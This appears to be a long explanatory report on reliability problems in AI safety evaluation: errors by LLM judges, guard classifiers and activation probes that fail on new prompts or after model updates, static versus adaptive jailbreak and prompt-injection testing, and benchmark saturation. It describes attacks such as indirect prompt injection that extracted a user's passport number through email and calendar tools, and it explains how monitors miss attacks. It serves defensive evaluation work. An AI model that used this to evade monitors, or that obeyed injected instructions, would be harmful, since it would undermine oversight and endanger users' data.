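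The direction of a judge's errors varies between studies, and even a stronger judge needs checking. *Judge Reliability Harness*, a testing tool from the research organisation RAND, automates part of that checking. It edits responses and tests whether the judge's grade changes when the meaning does and stays the same otherwise. In a preliminary trial of four judges on four benchmarks, none was reliable on all of them, and changes in formatting or length could cause errors.

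### Remedies and their costs

The simplest remedy that Schwinn and colleagues propose is to collect several flagged responses to each request instead of stopping at the first. If each flagged response had an independent 22% chance of being truly harmful, the chance that at least one was harmful would rise to 71% with five responses and 92% with ten. The real gain will be smaller when a judge misinterprets a request, because it may then make the same mistake on every response. Collecting more responses also takes more attempts, so testers need to allow every attack the same number of attempts.

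Their second remedy, ReliableBench, keeps the 41 of the 100 requests on which the judges were most accurate. Average accuracy rises to 70% on this subset, which still means three wrong verdicts in every ten on a balanced sample. The 70% is probably an overestimate, because the researchers chose the requests using the same labels they then used to measure accuracy, so some of the 41 may have been included by luck.

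A larger problem is that ReliableBench leaves out 59% of the requests. If judges are less accurate on propaganda than on violence, a benchmark of easily judged requests will contain less propaganda. A new model could then comply with requests for propaganda much more often without any change in its score. In Chouldechova and colleagues' terms, the subset measures a different distribution of goals. It is better suited to comparing two attacks than to supporting a claim that a model is safe. A tester who makes that safety claim should have people grade the omitted requests.

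JudgeStressTest, by contrast, collects 971 responses that at most one of the four judges got right. To check that such responses are hard for other judges too, Schwinn and colleagues left out each judge in turn and tested it on the responses that all the others got wrong. One judge's accuracy fell from 59% to 30%. The set is useful for finding weaknesses in a new judge, but it can't fairly rank a new judge against the original four, because it was built from responses they got wrong.

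Developers can also retrain a judge on responses from newer models. Singh and colleagues found that judges trained on newer answers graded older models' answers nearly as well as the old judges did, and sometimes better. But a retrained judge's scores aren't directly comparable with earlier ones, as Perspective's users found. Keeping the judge unchanged avoids this problem, but the judge may become less accurate.

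## Do guard classifiers' test scores hold on new prompts and after the underlying model is updated?

Many companies choose a guard classifier partly by its published test scores. Those scores can be too high if the guard's developer trained it on the test prompts, or if real prompts are harder to classify than the ones in the test. Some guards also read the internal state of the model they protect, so an update to that model can change their accuracy even if the guard itself hasn't changed.

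### Public prompts and new ones

*Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten publicly available guards on harmful and harmless prompts. Most of the prompts came from public datasets such as JailbreakBench, but 145 were new. The study gives separate public and new scores for nine of the guards, and all nine were less accurate on the new prompts. The table shows five of them. Its last two columns cover only the harmful prompts and are calculated from the study's overall figures. Most values in these columns are ranges because the study doesn't report how many of the ten harmless new prompts each guard allowed.

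| Guard | Accuracy, public prompts | Accuracy, new prompts | Harmful public prompts caught | Harmful new prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3Guard-8B | 91.0% | 33.8% | about 90% | 29–36% |
| WildGuard-7B | 87.1% | 41.5% | about 84% | 37–44% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B | 84.8% | 46.9% | about 82% | 43–50% |
| Llama Guard 3 8B | 51.1% | 24.8% | 21–22% | 19–27% |
| Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B | 56.2% | 49.7% | about 50% | 46–53% |

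The study reports 1,445 prompts in total, but the counts by source in its dataset table add up to 1,545. The extra 100 are all in the harmless-prompt column, so they don't affect the last two columns above.

Some of the falls in accuracy come from the different mix of prompts. More than a third of the public prompts were harmless, compared with only ten of the 145 new ones. Llama Guard 3 8B lets nearly every prompt through, so it is more accurate on a set with more harmless prompts. Its accuracy fell by 26 points on the new set, even though it caught about the same share of harmful prompts in both.

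Qwen3Guard-8B caught about 90% of the harmful public prompts but only about a third of the new ones, a gap the mix can't explain. Young suggests that its developer may have trained it on the public prompts, but accepts that the data can't prove this. The new prompts were also subtler, because Young wrote them to sound like ordinary requests from researchers or businesses. One public prompt is a request for a script that hijacks computers to mine cryptocurrency, whereas one of the new prompts is "What security mechanisms protect against social engineering?" A guard trained on neither prompt might still catch only the first, and some readers would consider the second harmless.

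Other results suggest that the type of prompt matters at least as much as whether it is public. Across all ten guards, 46% of the jailbreak prompts that other researchers had collected online in 2022 and 2023 got through, even though they had been public for years. *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026) found that Llama Guard caught 97.4% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench but only 28.9% of jailbreaks, although all of these prompts came from public datasets. A better test for contamination would compare public prompts with new ones written in the same way, so that the two sets differed only in whether the guard could have been trained on them.

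Young recommends judging guards mainly by how little accuracy they lose on new prompts, but a guard that guessed at random would lose none. Granite-Guardian-3.2-5B lost the least of the nine guards, 6.5 points, but it caught only about half of the harmful prompts, public or new, and 11.1% of the time it answered the prompt instead of classifying it. Granite-Guardian-3.3-8B is the better choice despite its larger loss, because it caught about as many of the new harmful prompts and far more of the public ones.

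Developers who write their own test prompts can also overestimate a guard. In *GuardNet*, Neves, Cruz Filho and colleagues (2026) had a language model write 50 test prompts for the guard they were building. They acknowledge some leakage, since the language model may have reproduced publicly known attacks. One version of the guard had an F1 score, which combines precision and recall on a scale from 0 to 1, of 0.87 on these prompts but only 0.67 on 200 unseen prompts from JailbreakBench. Half of the JailbreakBench prompts are harmful, so a guard that flagged every prompt would also score 0.67.

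### Holding out a whole dataset

Fomin used a stricter test that doesn't require writing new prompts. The study trained classifiers on about 105,000 prompts from 18 datasets, 47% of them malicious. These classifiers are probes, which classify prompts using the activations inside a language model, whereas Llama Guard uses the text itself. As Llama-3.1-8B processes a prompt, each of its layers produces a list of 4,096 numbers that represents the text so far. The probe multiplies each number by a fixed weight, adds the results to get a score, and flags the prompt if the score exceeds a threshold.

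In ordinary cross-validation, a tester shuffles all the prompts and splits them into five parts. They train the classifier on four parts and test it on the fifth, repeating this until each part has served as the test. Each part contains prompts from nearly every dataset, so the classifier has almost always trained on prompts from the same sources as the test prompts. In leave-one-dataset-out testing, the tester trains the classifier on all but one dataset and tests it on the one left out, then repeats this for every dataset and pools the results. Fomin merged two datasets that used the same setup, which left 17 rounds.

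The AUC (1 is a perfect ranking and 0.5 is chance) fell from 0.996 under ordinary cross-validation to 0.912 when the test dataset was held out of training. On three other language models, it fell from above 0.99 to between 0.829 and 0.920. Pooling scores across rounds may exaggerate the drop, because each round trains a different classifier and their scores may not be on the same scale.

On a dataset of ordinary emails from the company Enron, probes trained on other Enron emails wrongly flagged 0.8% of the messages, while probes that had never seen an Enron email wrongly flagged 17.4%. The losses varied widely between datasets, and accuracy on another fell by only 1.2 points.

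One possible explanation is that the classifiers learn to recognise datasets instead of attacks. Eleven of the 17 datasets contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a classifier that recognises the format of an Enron email can label it harmless without having learned to recognise attacks. Fomin trained another classifier on the activations to identify which dataset a prompt came from, and it was right 89% of the time, or 97% with a different encoding of the activations. Always guessing the largest dataset would have been right about 14% of the time.

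These shortcuts may not be the main cause of the gap, and Fomin doesn't claim they are. Removing the 14 features that looked most like shortcuts changed the AUC by only 0.1 points, apparently because other features carried the same information. Datasets that contain both kinds of prompts also had a large gap, averaging 12.5 points of accuracy after Fomin excluded one that was almost entirely malicious. Fomin tried seven standard methods for making a classifier less dependent on the source of its data, and none closed the gap.

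Leave-one-dataset-out testing can still overestimate how well a guard handles new prompts when two datasets are alike. Holding out AdvBench, for example, leaves similar requests from HarmBench in the training data. The probes caught 71.1% of the requests in these two datasets when Fomin held out one dataset at a time, but only 44.6% when both were held out. The method also doesn't measure how well a guard resists attackers who revise their prompts to get past it.

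### Simulated changes to the underlying model

If a guard reads only the text of a prompt, updating the model it protects doesn't change its verdict. But companies also fine-tune guards for their own fields, which can stop them from working. *When Safety Geometry Collapses* reports that fine-tuning on entirely harmless data cut the refusal rate of IBM's Granite Guardian from 85% to 0%. All of its outputs became ambiguous, so it may have partly lost the ability to give a verdict in the required form.

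A probe is more closely tied to the model it protects. Its developer fits the probe's weights and threshold to the activations of one checkpoint, and updating the model changes those activations.

Sahoo, Jain and colleagues (2026) argue in *I Can't Believe It's Not Robust* that even a tiny change can make such a classifier useless. They recorded the activations of two small Qwen models on 10,000 online comments, half of them toxic, and scaled each activation vector to a length of 1. A linear classifier trained on these vectors had an AUC of 0.85 to 0.90. Sahoo and colleagues then simulated model updates by adding random noise to the vectors without changing the classifier. At a noise level (σ) of 0.02, the AUC fell to about 0.50.

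The classifier's average confidence fell only from 0.85 to 0.73, and 72% of its errors had a confidence above 0.8. Confidence stayed high because a linear classifier's confidence depends on how far a score is from the threshold. Noise pushes scores in both directions, and many end up far from the threshold on the wrong side. An operator who monitored only average confidence could miss a serious failure.

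The simulated change was much larger than Sahoo and colleagues state. They describe σ = 0.02 as turning each vector by about 1°, which would be true if the whole perturbation had a length of 0.02. But according to their appendix, they added noise of that size to each of the vector's 896 coordinates. Random noise in so many dimensions is almost perpendicular to the original vector, so

length of the perturbation ≈ 0.02 × √896 ≈ 0.60

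angle ≈ arctan(0.60) ≈ 31°

The appendix's own estimate of the signal-to-noise ratio includes the figure 896 × 0.02² = 0.358, which is the square of this length.

Another of their results is hard to reconcile with the appendix. In one version of the simulation, they added the same small vector to the activations for every comment. This should move all the scores by nearly the same amount and leave their order, and therefore the AUC, almost unchanged. Yet they report that the AUC fell to about chance here too. Their code may do something the appendix doesn't describe, so the finding needs independent replication.

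Sahoo and colleagues also conclude that instruction tuning, which trains a model to follow users' requests, makes toxic and harmless text about 20% harder to separate. But the instruction-tuned model they tested had 4 billion parameters and the other had 0.6 billion, so they can't tell how much of the difference came from instruction tuning.

### Tests across real updates

Sahoo and colleagues acknowledge that real updates may change activations in ways their noise did not. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested probes on two real successors of each of four models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. One successor was the original developer's instruction-tuned version. DeepSeek made the other by distillation, in this case fine-tuning the model on text written by a stronger reasoning model. Tsatsos trained each probe on the original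 model using XSTest and applied it unchanged to both successors.

The probes' AUC changed by between −0.011 and +0.027. This wasn't because the models had barely changed. Distillation turned the activations for individual prompts by about 16° to 38°, so the 31° turn in the simulation is a realistic size for a major update. (Reinforcement learning alone turned them by only about 1°.)

The probes probably kept working because fine-tuning changes the same weights for every prompt. It therefore tends to move the activations of similar prompts in similar ways, so harmful and harmless prompts can stay separate. The simulated noise, by contrast, moved each comment's activations in its own random direction.

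Tsatsos's results also contradict the claim about instruction tuning. New probes trained on the four instruction-tuned models separated safe from unsafe prompts better than the original probes did on the original models of the same size, with AUCs 0.016 to 0.052 higher.

Changing the prompts lowered the probes' scores far more than changing the model did. On the original models, the probes had an AUC of 0.878 to 0.931 on XSTest but only 0.669 to 0.840 on OR-Bench, which also includes harmless prompts that sound harmful. A probe's score on familiar prompts may therefore hold on a new model but still poorly predict the probe's accuracy on unfamiliar prompts.

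In other tests, updates did reduce AUC. In *Do Activation Monitors Survive Model Updates?*, Duan (2026) applied twelve kinds of update to two models and tested probes for four tasks, such as detecting harmful requests and personal information. Quantisation, which stores a model's weights less precisely to save memory, lowered a probe's AUC by 0.05 or more in only about 2% of cases. LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains only a small set of added weights, did so in 43% of cases, and a version that combines it with quantisation in 54%. After either kind of fine-tuning, 13.75% of probes had an AUC below 0.70.

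The results also depended heavily on the task. Across all the updates, 57% of probes for personal information lost at least 0.05 of AUC, compared with 36% of probes for harmful requests and 8% of those trained on XSTest. This may partly explain why Tsatsos, who also trained on XSTest, found so little loss. The choice of layer may matter too, because Duan tested six layers of each model, including some that might suit the task poorly, while Tsatsos chose the layers that worked best.

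Duan found that retraining the probes on the updated models recovered most of the loss, so the models still represented the relevant differences between prompts. *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models* (2026) suggests that probes can also be designed in advance to withstand updates. Its probes use a prompt's similarity to a set of reference texts instead of the raw activations, and were less affected by fine-tuning and quantisation than standard probes.

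### A fixed threshold can fail even when AUC holds

As with Perspective, a fixed threshold can give different results even when AUC barely changes. In *Operating-Point Failure of Frozen Guardrail Probes Under Backbone Updates*, Shire and Kim (2026) set each probe's threshold to flag 1% of harmless prompts, then kept the probe and threshold fixed through 16 public model updates. They tested two of the updates again with a second set of prompts, for 18 tests in all. AUC never changed by more than 0.0058, but the share of harmless prompts flagged at least doubled in ten tests and fell by more than half in one. The table shows four updates.

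| Update | AUC | Harmless prompts flagged, relative to before | Harmful prompts caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-7B v0.1, base to instruction-tuned | 0.917 → 0.911 | 17.4 times | 39.6% → 79.1% |
| Llama-3-8B to Llama-3.1-8B | 0.916 → 0.916 | 3.2 times | 42.0% → 57.0% |
| Mistral-7B-Instruct, v0.1 to v0.2 | 0.978 → 0.973 | 0.06 times | 73.8% → 36.5% |
| OLMo-2, between two stages of fine-tuning | 0.986 → 0.986 | 1.05 times | 82.9% → 83.7% |

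In the first of these updates, the share of harmless prompts flagged rose from 1.01% to 15.12%. (The table's 17.4 is an average of ratios over many random splits of the prompts, so it differs slightly from the ratio of these two figures.) A service receiving a million harmless prompts a day would go from blocking about 10,000 to blocking about 151,000.

A modest shift in the scores can cause many more false alarms without changing the AUC. If the scores of harmless prompts follow a normal distribution, a threshold that flags 1% of them is 2.33 standard deviations above their average. Suppose an update raises every score, for harmless and harmful prompts alike, by 1.3 standard deviations. The threshold is then only 1.03 standard deviations above the new average, so about 15% of harmless prompts exceed it, but the ranking and the AUC stay the same. Real updates also change the spread of the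 scores. Shire and Kim found that the average and the spread together accounted for the change in false alarms, to within a factor of 1.5, in 57 of 63 cases.

The update to Mistral-7B-Instruct v0.2 is more worrying for safety because the probe caught only half as many harmful prompts afterwards. A company monitoring complaints about wrongly blocked prompts would have seen fewer and might have concluded that the guard had improved.

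It is uncertain how often updates cause such failures. The share of harmless prompts flagged rose or fell by at least a factor of two in eight of the nine tests in the study's first phase, but in only three of nine in its second. Nearly all the first-phase updates turned a base model into an instruction-tuned one, while the second phase mostly covered later updates to models that were already instruction-tuned. The prompt format also differed between the two phases, so the type of update may not explain the difference. None of the models had more than 9 billion parameters.

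A company can check for this problem without labelling new prompts if it keeps the harmless prompts it used to set the threshold. It runs them through the updated model and counts how many the probe flags. Shire and Kim compared this check with one based on AUC, using probes on many layers. When the false alarm rate had at least doubled or halved, the stored-prompt check detected the problem 93.6% of the time and the AUC check 1.9% of the time. The stored-prompt check also gave a false warning in 11.4% of the other cases.

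If the rate has changed, the company can use the same prompts to choose a new threshold. In the nine first-phase tests, this brought false alarms back to within 2% of their target rate. The new threshold doesn't necessarily restore the old detection rate. After the first update in the table, the probe seemed to catch twice as many harmful prompts as before, but with the new threshold it caught 35.1%, slightly fewer than the original 39.6%. The extra detections had come from flagging more prompts of every kind. The stored prompts also need to resemble the ones the service receives, or the new threshold will be wrong for its users.

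A company that has kept its labelled training prompts can retrain the probe on the updated model instead. *Train Once, Transfer Where?* (2026) describes this as inexpensive and usually preferable to reusing the old probe. The retrained probe needs a new threshold and a new test, ideally on prompts from a source not in its training data.

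## What does a low attack success rate show once a defence has been trained on known attacks?

When researchers publish a working attack, developers can train their models and guard classifiers to resist it. Its attack success rate (ASR) then falls, often to nearly zero. The low ASR shows that the published attack no longer works on that system, but attackers can write new ones. Guard classifiers miss many unfamiliar prompts even when nobody is looking for their weaknesses, as a determined attacker would.

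A static evaluation uses attacks chosen before the defence existed or without regard to it. In an adaptive evaluation, the tester revises the attacks in response to the defence.

### A claim about the strongest attacker

A claim that a system is robust is a claim about the best attack available to someone with given resources:

ASR at budget B = the highest ASR of any attack that costs no more than B

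An attacker's budget can be measured in tries, computing power, money or expert time. Nobody can try every possible attack, so a test gives only a lower bound on the highest attack success rate (ASR) achievable within that budget. An ASR of 60% shows that the system is weak, but an ASR of 0% could mean either that the system is strong or that the tester's attacks were poor.

A 0% attack success rate on a static test is even less informative if the defence was trained on the attacks in that test. As with contamination, the defence may have learned to recognise the wording of the test items without learning to recognise what the attacker wants.

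### Lessons from image classifiers

Researchers had the same problem with image classifiers, which can mislabel a picture after small changes to its pixels. *AutoDojo* (Ma, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports that many early defences seemed robust against fixed attacks until a 2018 study adapted the attacks to them. In 2020, another study broke thirteen defences whose developers had already run their own adaptive tests. The value of an adaptive test therefore depends on the skill of the attacker who runs it.

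Standard attack suites were meant to make testing depend less on the tester's skill. Croce and Hein (2020), in *Reliable Evaluation of Adversarial Robustness with an Ensemble of Diverse Parameter-free Attacks*, combined four automated attacks that need no tuning into a suite called AutoAttack. They ran it on more than 50 published models and measured robust accuracy, the share of images a model still classifies correctly under attack. Robust accuracy was lower than the published figure for all but one model, often by more than 10%.

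*RobustBench* (Croce, Andriushchenko and colleagues, 2020) then built a public leaderboard around AutoAttack. It set a fixed limit on how much an attack could change each pixel, which in one ranking was 8 steps on a scale of 255. It excluded kinds of defence that often make standard attacks fail without making the model more robust. To discourage developers from tuning their defences to AutoAttack, the leaderboard flagged results that might be unreliable and invited outsiders to submit adaptive attacks. A separate column gave each model's lowest accuracy under any known attack, so a new attack could worsen a model's entry without any change to the model.

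Researchers disagreed about whether even the fixed budget was the right one. *Is RobustBench/AutoAttack a suitable Benchmark for Adversarial Robustness?* (2021) argues that the 8-step limit is unrealistically generous to attackers, because simple software can detect nearly all the altered images. Language models have no comparable standard limit, and automated attacks on them are slower and less reliable than those on image classifiers.

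### Twelve defences retested

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested twelve published defences for language models. Some were meant to stop jailbreaks, in which the user tries to get a harmful answer. Others were meant to stop indirect prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in an email or other material that the model reads for someone else. Most had a reported attack success rate near zero in their original evaluations.

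The researchers tested each defence with whichever of their attacks they thought most likely to beat it, and also held an online competition with more than 500 participants. The attack success rate (ASR) was above 90% for most of the defences. MetaSecAlign, a model trained on examples of prompt injection, had an ASR of 2% on a static benchmark and 96% under adaptive attack. The researchers checked the successful attacks by hand, so judge errors are unlikely to explain the increase.

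Nasr and colleagues warn that their figures can't be used to rank the defences, because they tested different defences on different benchmarks. They also assumed an attacker with a large amount of computing power, since they wanted to know whether each defence could be broken rather than how hard it was to break. An attack success rate of 96% therefore doesn't mean that an ordinary user would succeed 96% of the time.

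### Stored and new attacks on Gemini

Google DeepMind had reached similar conclusions about its own models five months earlier. In *Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections*, Shi, Lin and colleagues (2025) added eight defences to Gemini 2.0, one at a time, and tested each with three automated attack methods. They used each method to develop static attacks against the undefended model and adaptive attacks against the defended one. The adaptive attacks did at least as well as the static ones in 16 of the 24 combinations of defence and attack method.

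In the other eight, the adaptive attacks succeeded less often than the static ones, perhaps because the defences gave the automated search misleading feedback. But an attacker who can adapt can also reuse old attacks, so the true adaptive ASR can't be lower than the static one. When a test finds a lower adaptive rate, the search has missed attacks that work, and the tester should report the higher of the two rates.

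Google trained Gemini 2.5 partly on attacks that had worked in its earlier tests. On 1,799 stored prompts containing attacks developed against Gemini 2.0, the attack success rate fell from 92% for Gemini 2.0 to 18% for Gemini 2.5. Shi and colleagues then developed new attacks against Gemini 2.5. The table shows how often these attacks extracted a user's passport number through an email or calendar tool, compared with the same methods on Gemini 2.0.

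| Attack method | Email, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 | Calendar, Gemini 2.0 → 2.5 |
|---|---|---|
| TAP | 99.8% → 53.6% | 100% → 94.6% |
| Actor Critic | 66.2% → 40.8% | 96.8% → 59.6% |
| Beam Search | 74.8% → 4.2% | 98.6% → 0% |

The average fell by 47 percentage points, which the study reports as 47%. But an attacker can choose the best method, and in the calendar test the best method still worked 94.6% of the time. Google had left the calendar tool out of the training data, which may be why the model resisted attacks less well there than with email. But the stored prompts also used tools left out of training, so unfamiliar tools alone can't explain why the static ASR was so much lower. The exact size of the gap is uncertain because the stored set covered a different mix of tools and private data.

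These tests left out the other safeguards in Google's products. Adding a written warning that told the model not to reveal private information cut TAP's success rate in the calendar test from 94.6% to 6.2%. An adaptive test can therefore show that a defence works, at least against the attacks tried. Shi and colleagues caution that the warning may be less effective against more complex attacks.

### Two measurements of the gap

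*Defending against Adaptive Prompt Injection Attacks via Reasoning-enabled Task Alignment* (He, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tests seven existing defences on two small open models and reports the highest attack success rate each defence allowed under five static attacks and under six adaptive ones. Averaged over the defences, this maximum rose from 21.7% under static attacks to 41.8% under adaptive attacks on Qwen3-4B, and by 11.5 percentage points on Llama-3.1-8B.

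Part of this gap may come from the choice of test cases rather than the defences. The static tests covered 420 cases, but the adaptive tests were so expensive that He and colleagues ran them on only 40, chosen because the undefended model was vulnerable to them. The highest ASR on Qwen3-4B with no defence also rose, from 46.2% in the static tests to 57.5% in the adaptive ones. Running the static attacks on the same 40 cases would show how much the choice of cases matters. That choice probably can't explain the largest increases, such as the rise from 5.7% to 50.0% for PIGuard, a classifier that filters out injected instructions.

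He and colleagues also trained Qwen3-4B in several ways, which tests more directly whether training on fixed attacks is enough. The static attacks in the table come from different families than the fixed attacks used in training.

| Training | Static ASR | Adaptive ASR |
|---|---|---|
| None | 33.3% | 57.5% |
| Fixed attacks only | 26.0% | 50.0% |
| Varied attacks written by a trained attacker model | 4.2% | 17.5% |
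| The same, plus reasoning about the user's task | 2.9% | 7.5% |

Training on fixed attacks gave little protection even against other published attacks. Training on more varied attacks helped much more in both kinds of test. The final 7.5% is only three successful attacks in 40 adaptive cases, so the true rate could plausibly be from about 3% to 20%. The last two rows differ by only four cases, which could be due to chance.

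Le, Gondi and colleagues (2026), in *Self-Evolving Defense*, tested a defence that turns each successful attack into a written rule and gives the model the relevant rules when it receives later requests, without changing the model's weights. The table shows the attack success rate (ASR) on HarmBench requests against this defence, with DeepSeek-V4-Flash as the underlying model, and against Llama Guard 3. The two adaptive methods had a fixed number of queries per request.

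| Defence | Stored attacks | AutoDAN-Turbo (adaptive) | X-Teaming (adaptive) |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 25.6% | 98.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama Guard 3 | 8.2% | 97.9% | 39.9% |
| Self-Evolving Defense | 3.1% | 17.8% | 7.8% |

A fair comparison sets each of Llama Guard's attack success rates against the undefended model's rate in the same column. By that measure, Llama Guard stopped about two thirds of the stored attacks that would otherwise have succeeded, a fifth of those from X-Teaming, and almost none from AutoDAN-Turbo. Comparing its 8.2% directly with its 97.9% would exaggerate how much protection it lost, because AutoDAN-Turbo was also far more successful against the undefended model.

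Self-Evolving Defense did much better, but it changed during the test. It started with no rules and added them as attacks succeeded, so the order of the requests could affect its score. In a test on another model, GLM-5.2, X-Teaming's success rate was 23.4% with no defence, 9.4% when the rules kept changing, and 13.4% when the researchers froze the rules after the first 100 requests. Le and colleagues used only existing attack methods, so an attack designed around this defence might do better.

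### What static tests are good for

Static tests need few resources, and anyone can repeat them exactly on the next version of a model. If the attack success rate (ASR) on stored attacks rises and the judge and settings haven't changed, the model or its safeguards have probably got worse. The tester can read the newly successful cases to see what went wrong. A higher ASR on an adaptive test is harder to interpret, because the attacker may have performed better this time.

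A low static ASR also has some practical value. Many attackers probably copy published attacks instead of developing their own, and Nasr and colleagues accept that filters can stop some unsophisticated attacks. But a static test supports claims only about attackers who reuse those attacks, as Mitra's replay of old attacks on Gemma 3 showed.

*EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of safety evaluation, recommends testing a defence with both attacks that the developer held out of training and attacks adapted to the finished defence. The held-out attacks test whether protection extends beyond the training examples, and the adaptive attacks test whether someone can get around the defence.

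### Why adaptive scores are hard to compare

Adaptive tests can give very different results for the same defence. Nasr et al. and He et al. both tested the three defences shown in the table. MELON looks for hidden instructions by running the model a second time without the user's request.

| Defence | October 2025 study | June 2026 study, Qwen3-4B | June 2026 study, Llama-3.1-8B |
|---|---|---|---|
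| PIGuard | 71% | 50.0% | 35.0% |
| MELON | 95% | 30.0% | 32.5% |
| MetaSecAlign | 96% | 25.0% | 20.0% |

PIGuard seems the strongest of the three defences in the 2025 study and the weakest in the 2026 one. All the 2026 figures in the table come from an automated search whose default settings He and colleagues took from the 2025 study, so even similar attack methods can produce very different scores. The underlying models and test cases differed, and the budgets may have too. The attacker's knowledge also matters, as the attack success rate against MELON was 95% when the attacker knew exactly how it worked and 76% without that knowledge.

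Ma and colleagues object that tests with human attackers are not reproducible or easy to scale. In their benchmark, AutoDojo, a language model develops attacks within a small fixed budget, and the only feedback it gets is whether each attempt succeeded. With GPT-4o-mini as the underlying model, the attack success rate against PIGuard was 0% for the static attacks and 28.0% for AutoDojo's. Of the five defences that stopped almost all static attacks on that model, only Progent remained effective against AutoDojo's.

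Ma and colleagues use a weaker attacker to make their test more repeatable, so a stronger attack could succeed more often than the 28.0% they report. Because the attacking model is also part of the test, later scores may change if its owner updates or withdraws it, for the same reasons as when a judge changes.

### Fixing and reporting the budget

A fixed attack budget lets evaluators test whether a new version is harder to attack with the same effort. Reporting the attack success rate (ASR) at several budgets is even better. If every attack succeeds on the first try against one model and on the tenth against another, both models have an ASR of 100% after ten tries, but only the first has an ASR of 100% after one.

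Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026), in *Risk Under Pressure*, measure the budget in computing operations, since one try can take far more computation with one attack than with another. They tested the smallest and largest of three Qwen2.5 models with a simple attack. After ten tries, the attack success rate (ASR) was 99% for the smallest and 94% for the largest, but reaching an ASR of 50% took 8.2 trillion operations for the smallest and 22.8 trillion for the largest. Stronger resistance doesn't explain all of that difference, because a larger model needs more computation for every reply.

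Two tests with the same budget can still disagree if they use different attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3-4B with a version given extra safety training on attacks written in ordinary language. The ASR of PAIR, which writes attacks of that kind, fell from 98% to 75% on the safety-trained version. But the ASR of GCG, which produces unusual strings of characters, rose from 36% to 67%. A developer who tested only with PAIR would have seen an improvement and missed the greater vulnerability to GCG. The models were small and the attacks weren't adapted to specific defences, so stronger attackers might do better on both versions.

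*EvalSafetyGap* recommends reporting whether the attacks were adaptive, how many attempts and conversational turns they had, how the tester validated the judge, and which version of the model was tested. If a tester doesn't have the budget for an adaptive test of a defence, the report should say so. *How Diverse Are Layered Safeguards?* (2026) does this for the one defence it couldn't test adaptively within its budget.

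The report should also state what information the defence had during the test. In *0%, 45%, or 99%* (2026), a defence's measured benefit was statistically significant in three of four settings or in none, depending on which text the defence had access to during scoring. The attack, prompts and judge were the same, so a stronger attacker wouldn't have revealed the problem. The tester has to check that the defence gets only the information it would have in real use.

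## When does a safety benchmark stop telling models apart?

As developers train their models to resist known attacks, the best models' scores on a fixed safety benchmark bunch together near the top. If five models respond safely to between 97% and 99% of the same harmful requests, a buyer needs to know whether that two-percentage-point gap reflects a real difference.

Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, call a benchmark saturated when the top models' scores are both statistically indistinguishable and near the highest level any model seems able to reach. If the scores are indistinguishable but well below that ceiling, the benchmark has only stagnated, and a better kind of model may spread the scores out again.

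### Calculating the saturation index

Akhtar and colleagues turn this idea into a number between 0 and 1. They take the best score on a benchmark (s₁), the fifth-best score (s₅) and the number of test items (n), and calculate

effective number of items = √n

SE = √[(s₁(1 − s₁) + s₅(1 − s₅)) / √n]

R = (s₁ − s₅) / SE

saturation index = exp(−R²)

SE is the standard error of the gap between the two models, so R measures the size of the gap relative to the noise. The index is 1 when the two scores are equal and approaches 0 as the gap grows. Akhtar and colleagues call an index below 0.01 very low, one below 0.3 low, one below 0.7 moderate, one below 0.9 high, and anything above that very high.

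Suppose a benchmark has 400 harmful requests, and the best model responds safely to 99% of them and the fifth-best to 97%. The effective number of items is 20, so the standard error of the gap between the two scores is √((0.0099 + 0.0291) / 20), or 0.0442. The gap of 0.02 is 0.453 standard errors, which gives a high index of about 0.81.

An ordinary comparison of two percentages uses all 400 items, which gives a standard error of 0.0099. The gap is then 2.03 standard errors, just over the usual threshold of 1.96. The same scores are therefore highly saturated according to the index but statistically different according to the ordinary comparison.

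The textbook result is fragile because it rests on four failures by the best model and twelve by the fifth. Under an exact test, which suits such small counts, chance alone would produce a gap this large about 7% of the time. Results for each request would help more than either calculation. If the fifth model also failed the four requests that the best model failed, the two would differ on eight requests, all in the best model's favour. Chance would produce so one-sided a result less than 1% of the time.

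### What the default setting assumes

Taking the square root of n treats 400 items as if they held only as much information as 20 independent ones, and 10,000 items as if they held only as much as 100. This might be about right for a benchmark that repeats each request in twenty wordings, but Akhtar and colleagues chose it because their benchmarks range from a few dozen items to several hundred thousand, and they didn't want the largest to look unsaturated merely because of their size. It is a compromise for comparing very different benchmarks, and it gives little information about the noise in any one of them.

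The table shows how much this choice matters. The first four columns come from the study's worked examples, and the last is recalculated from them using the full number of items.

| Benchmark | Items | Gap, first to fifth | Index, default setting | Index, all items |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench (mixed tasks) | 1,000 | 1.09 points | 0.99 | 0.70 |
| MATH-500 (mathematics) | 500 | 1.0 | 0.92 | 0.14 |
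| LiveCodeBench (programming) | 1,000 | 3.9 | 0.77 | below 0.001 |
| TruthfulQA (misconceptions) | 817 | 6.7 | 0.55 | below 0.001 |
| Humanity's Last Exam (expert knowledge) | 2,500 | 11.4 | 0.22 | below 0.001 |

LiveCodeBench moves from high saturation to very low between the two settings. Across all 60 benchmarks, the two settings gave similar rankings, with a correlation of 0.92, but only 18.3% of benchmarks stayed in the same category. The index is therefore better for comparing the saturation of two benchmarks than for judging whether either is saturated.

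The index also can't show whether models have mastered a benchmark or are all stuck on it, because its formula depends mainly on the gap between the models and treats the best score so far as the ceiling. LiveBench has the highest index in the table, even though its best models scored only about 79%, which Akhtar and colleagues interpret as stagnation.

### What the survey of 60 benchmarks found

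With the default setting, 29 of the 60 benchmarks had high or very high saturation, and 14 of those were very high. Using all the items would lower every index that isn't already 1, so the count of 29 could not rise.

Akhtar and colleagues conclude that saturation increases with age. They found that 42.9% of benchmarks less than two years old were saturated, compared with 54.5% of those more than five years old. They acknowledge that this trend isn't statistically significant. With only 60 benchmarks, a difference of 11.6 points is less than one standard error, however the benchmarks are split by age. Age was a more consistent predictor in a model that considered several properties at once. Even so, the study can't show that age causes saturation, because older benchmarks also differ in how they were built and how many known faults they have.

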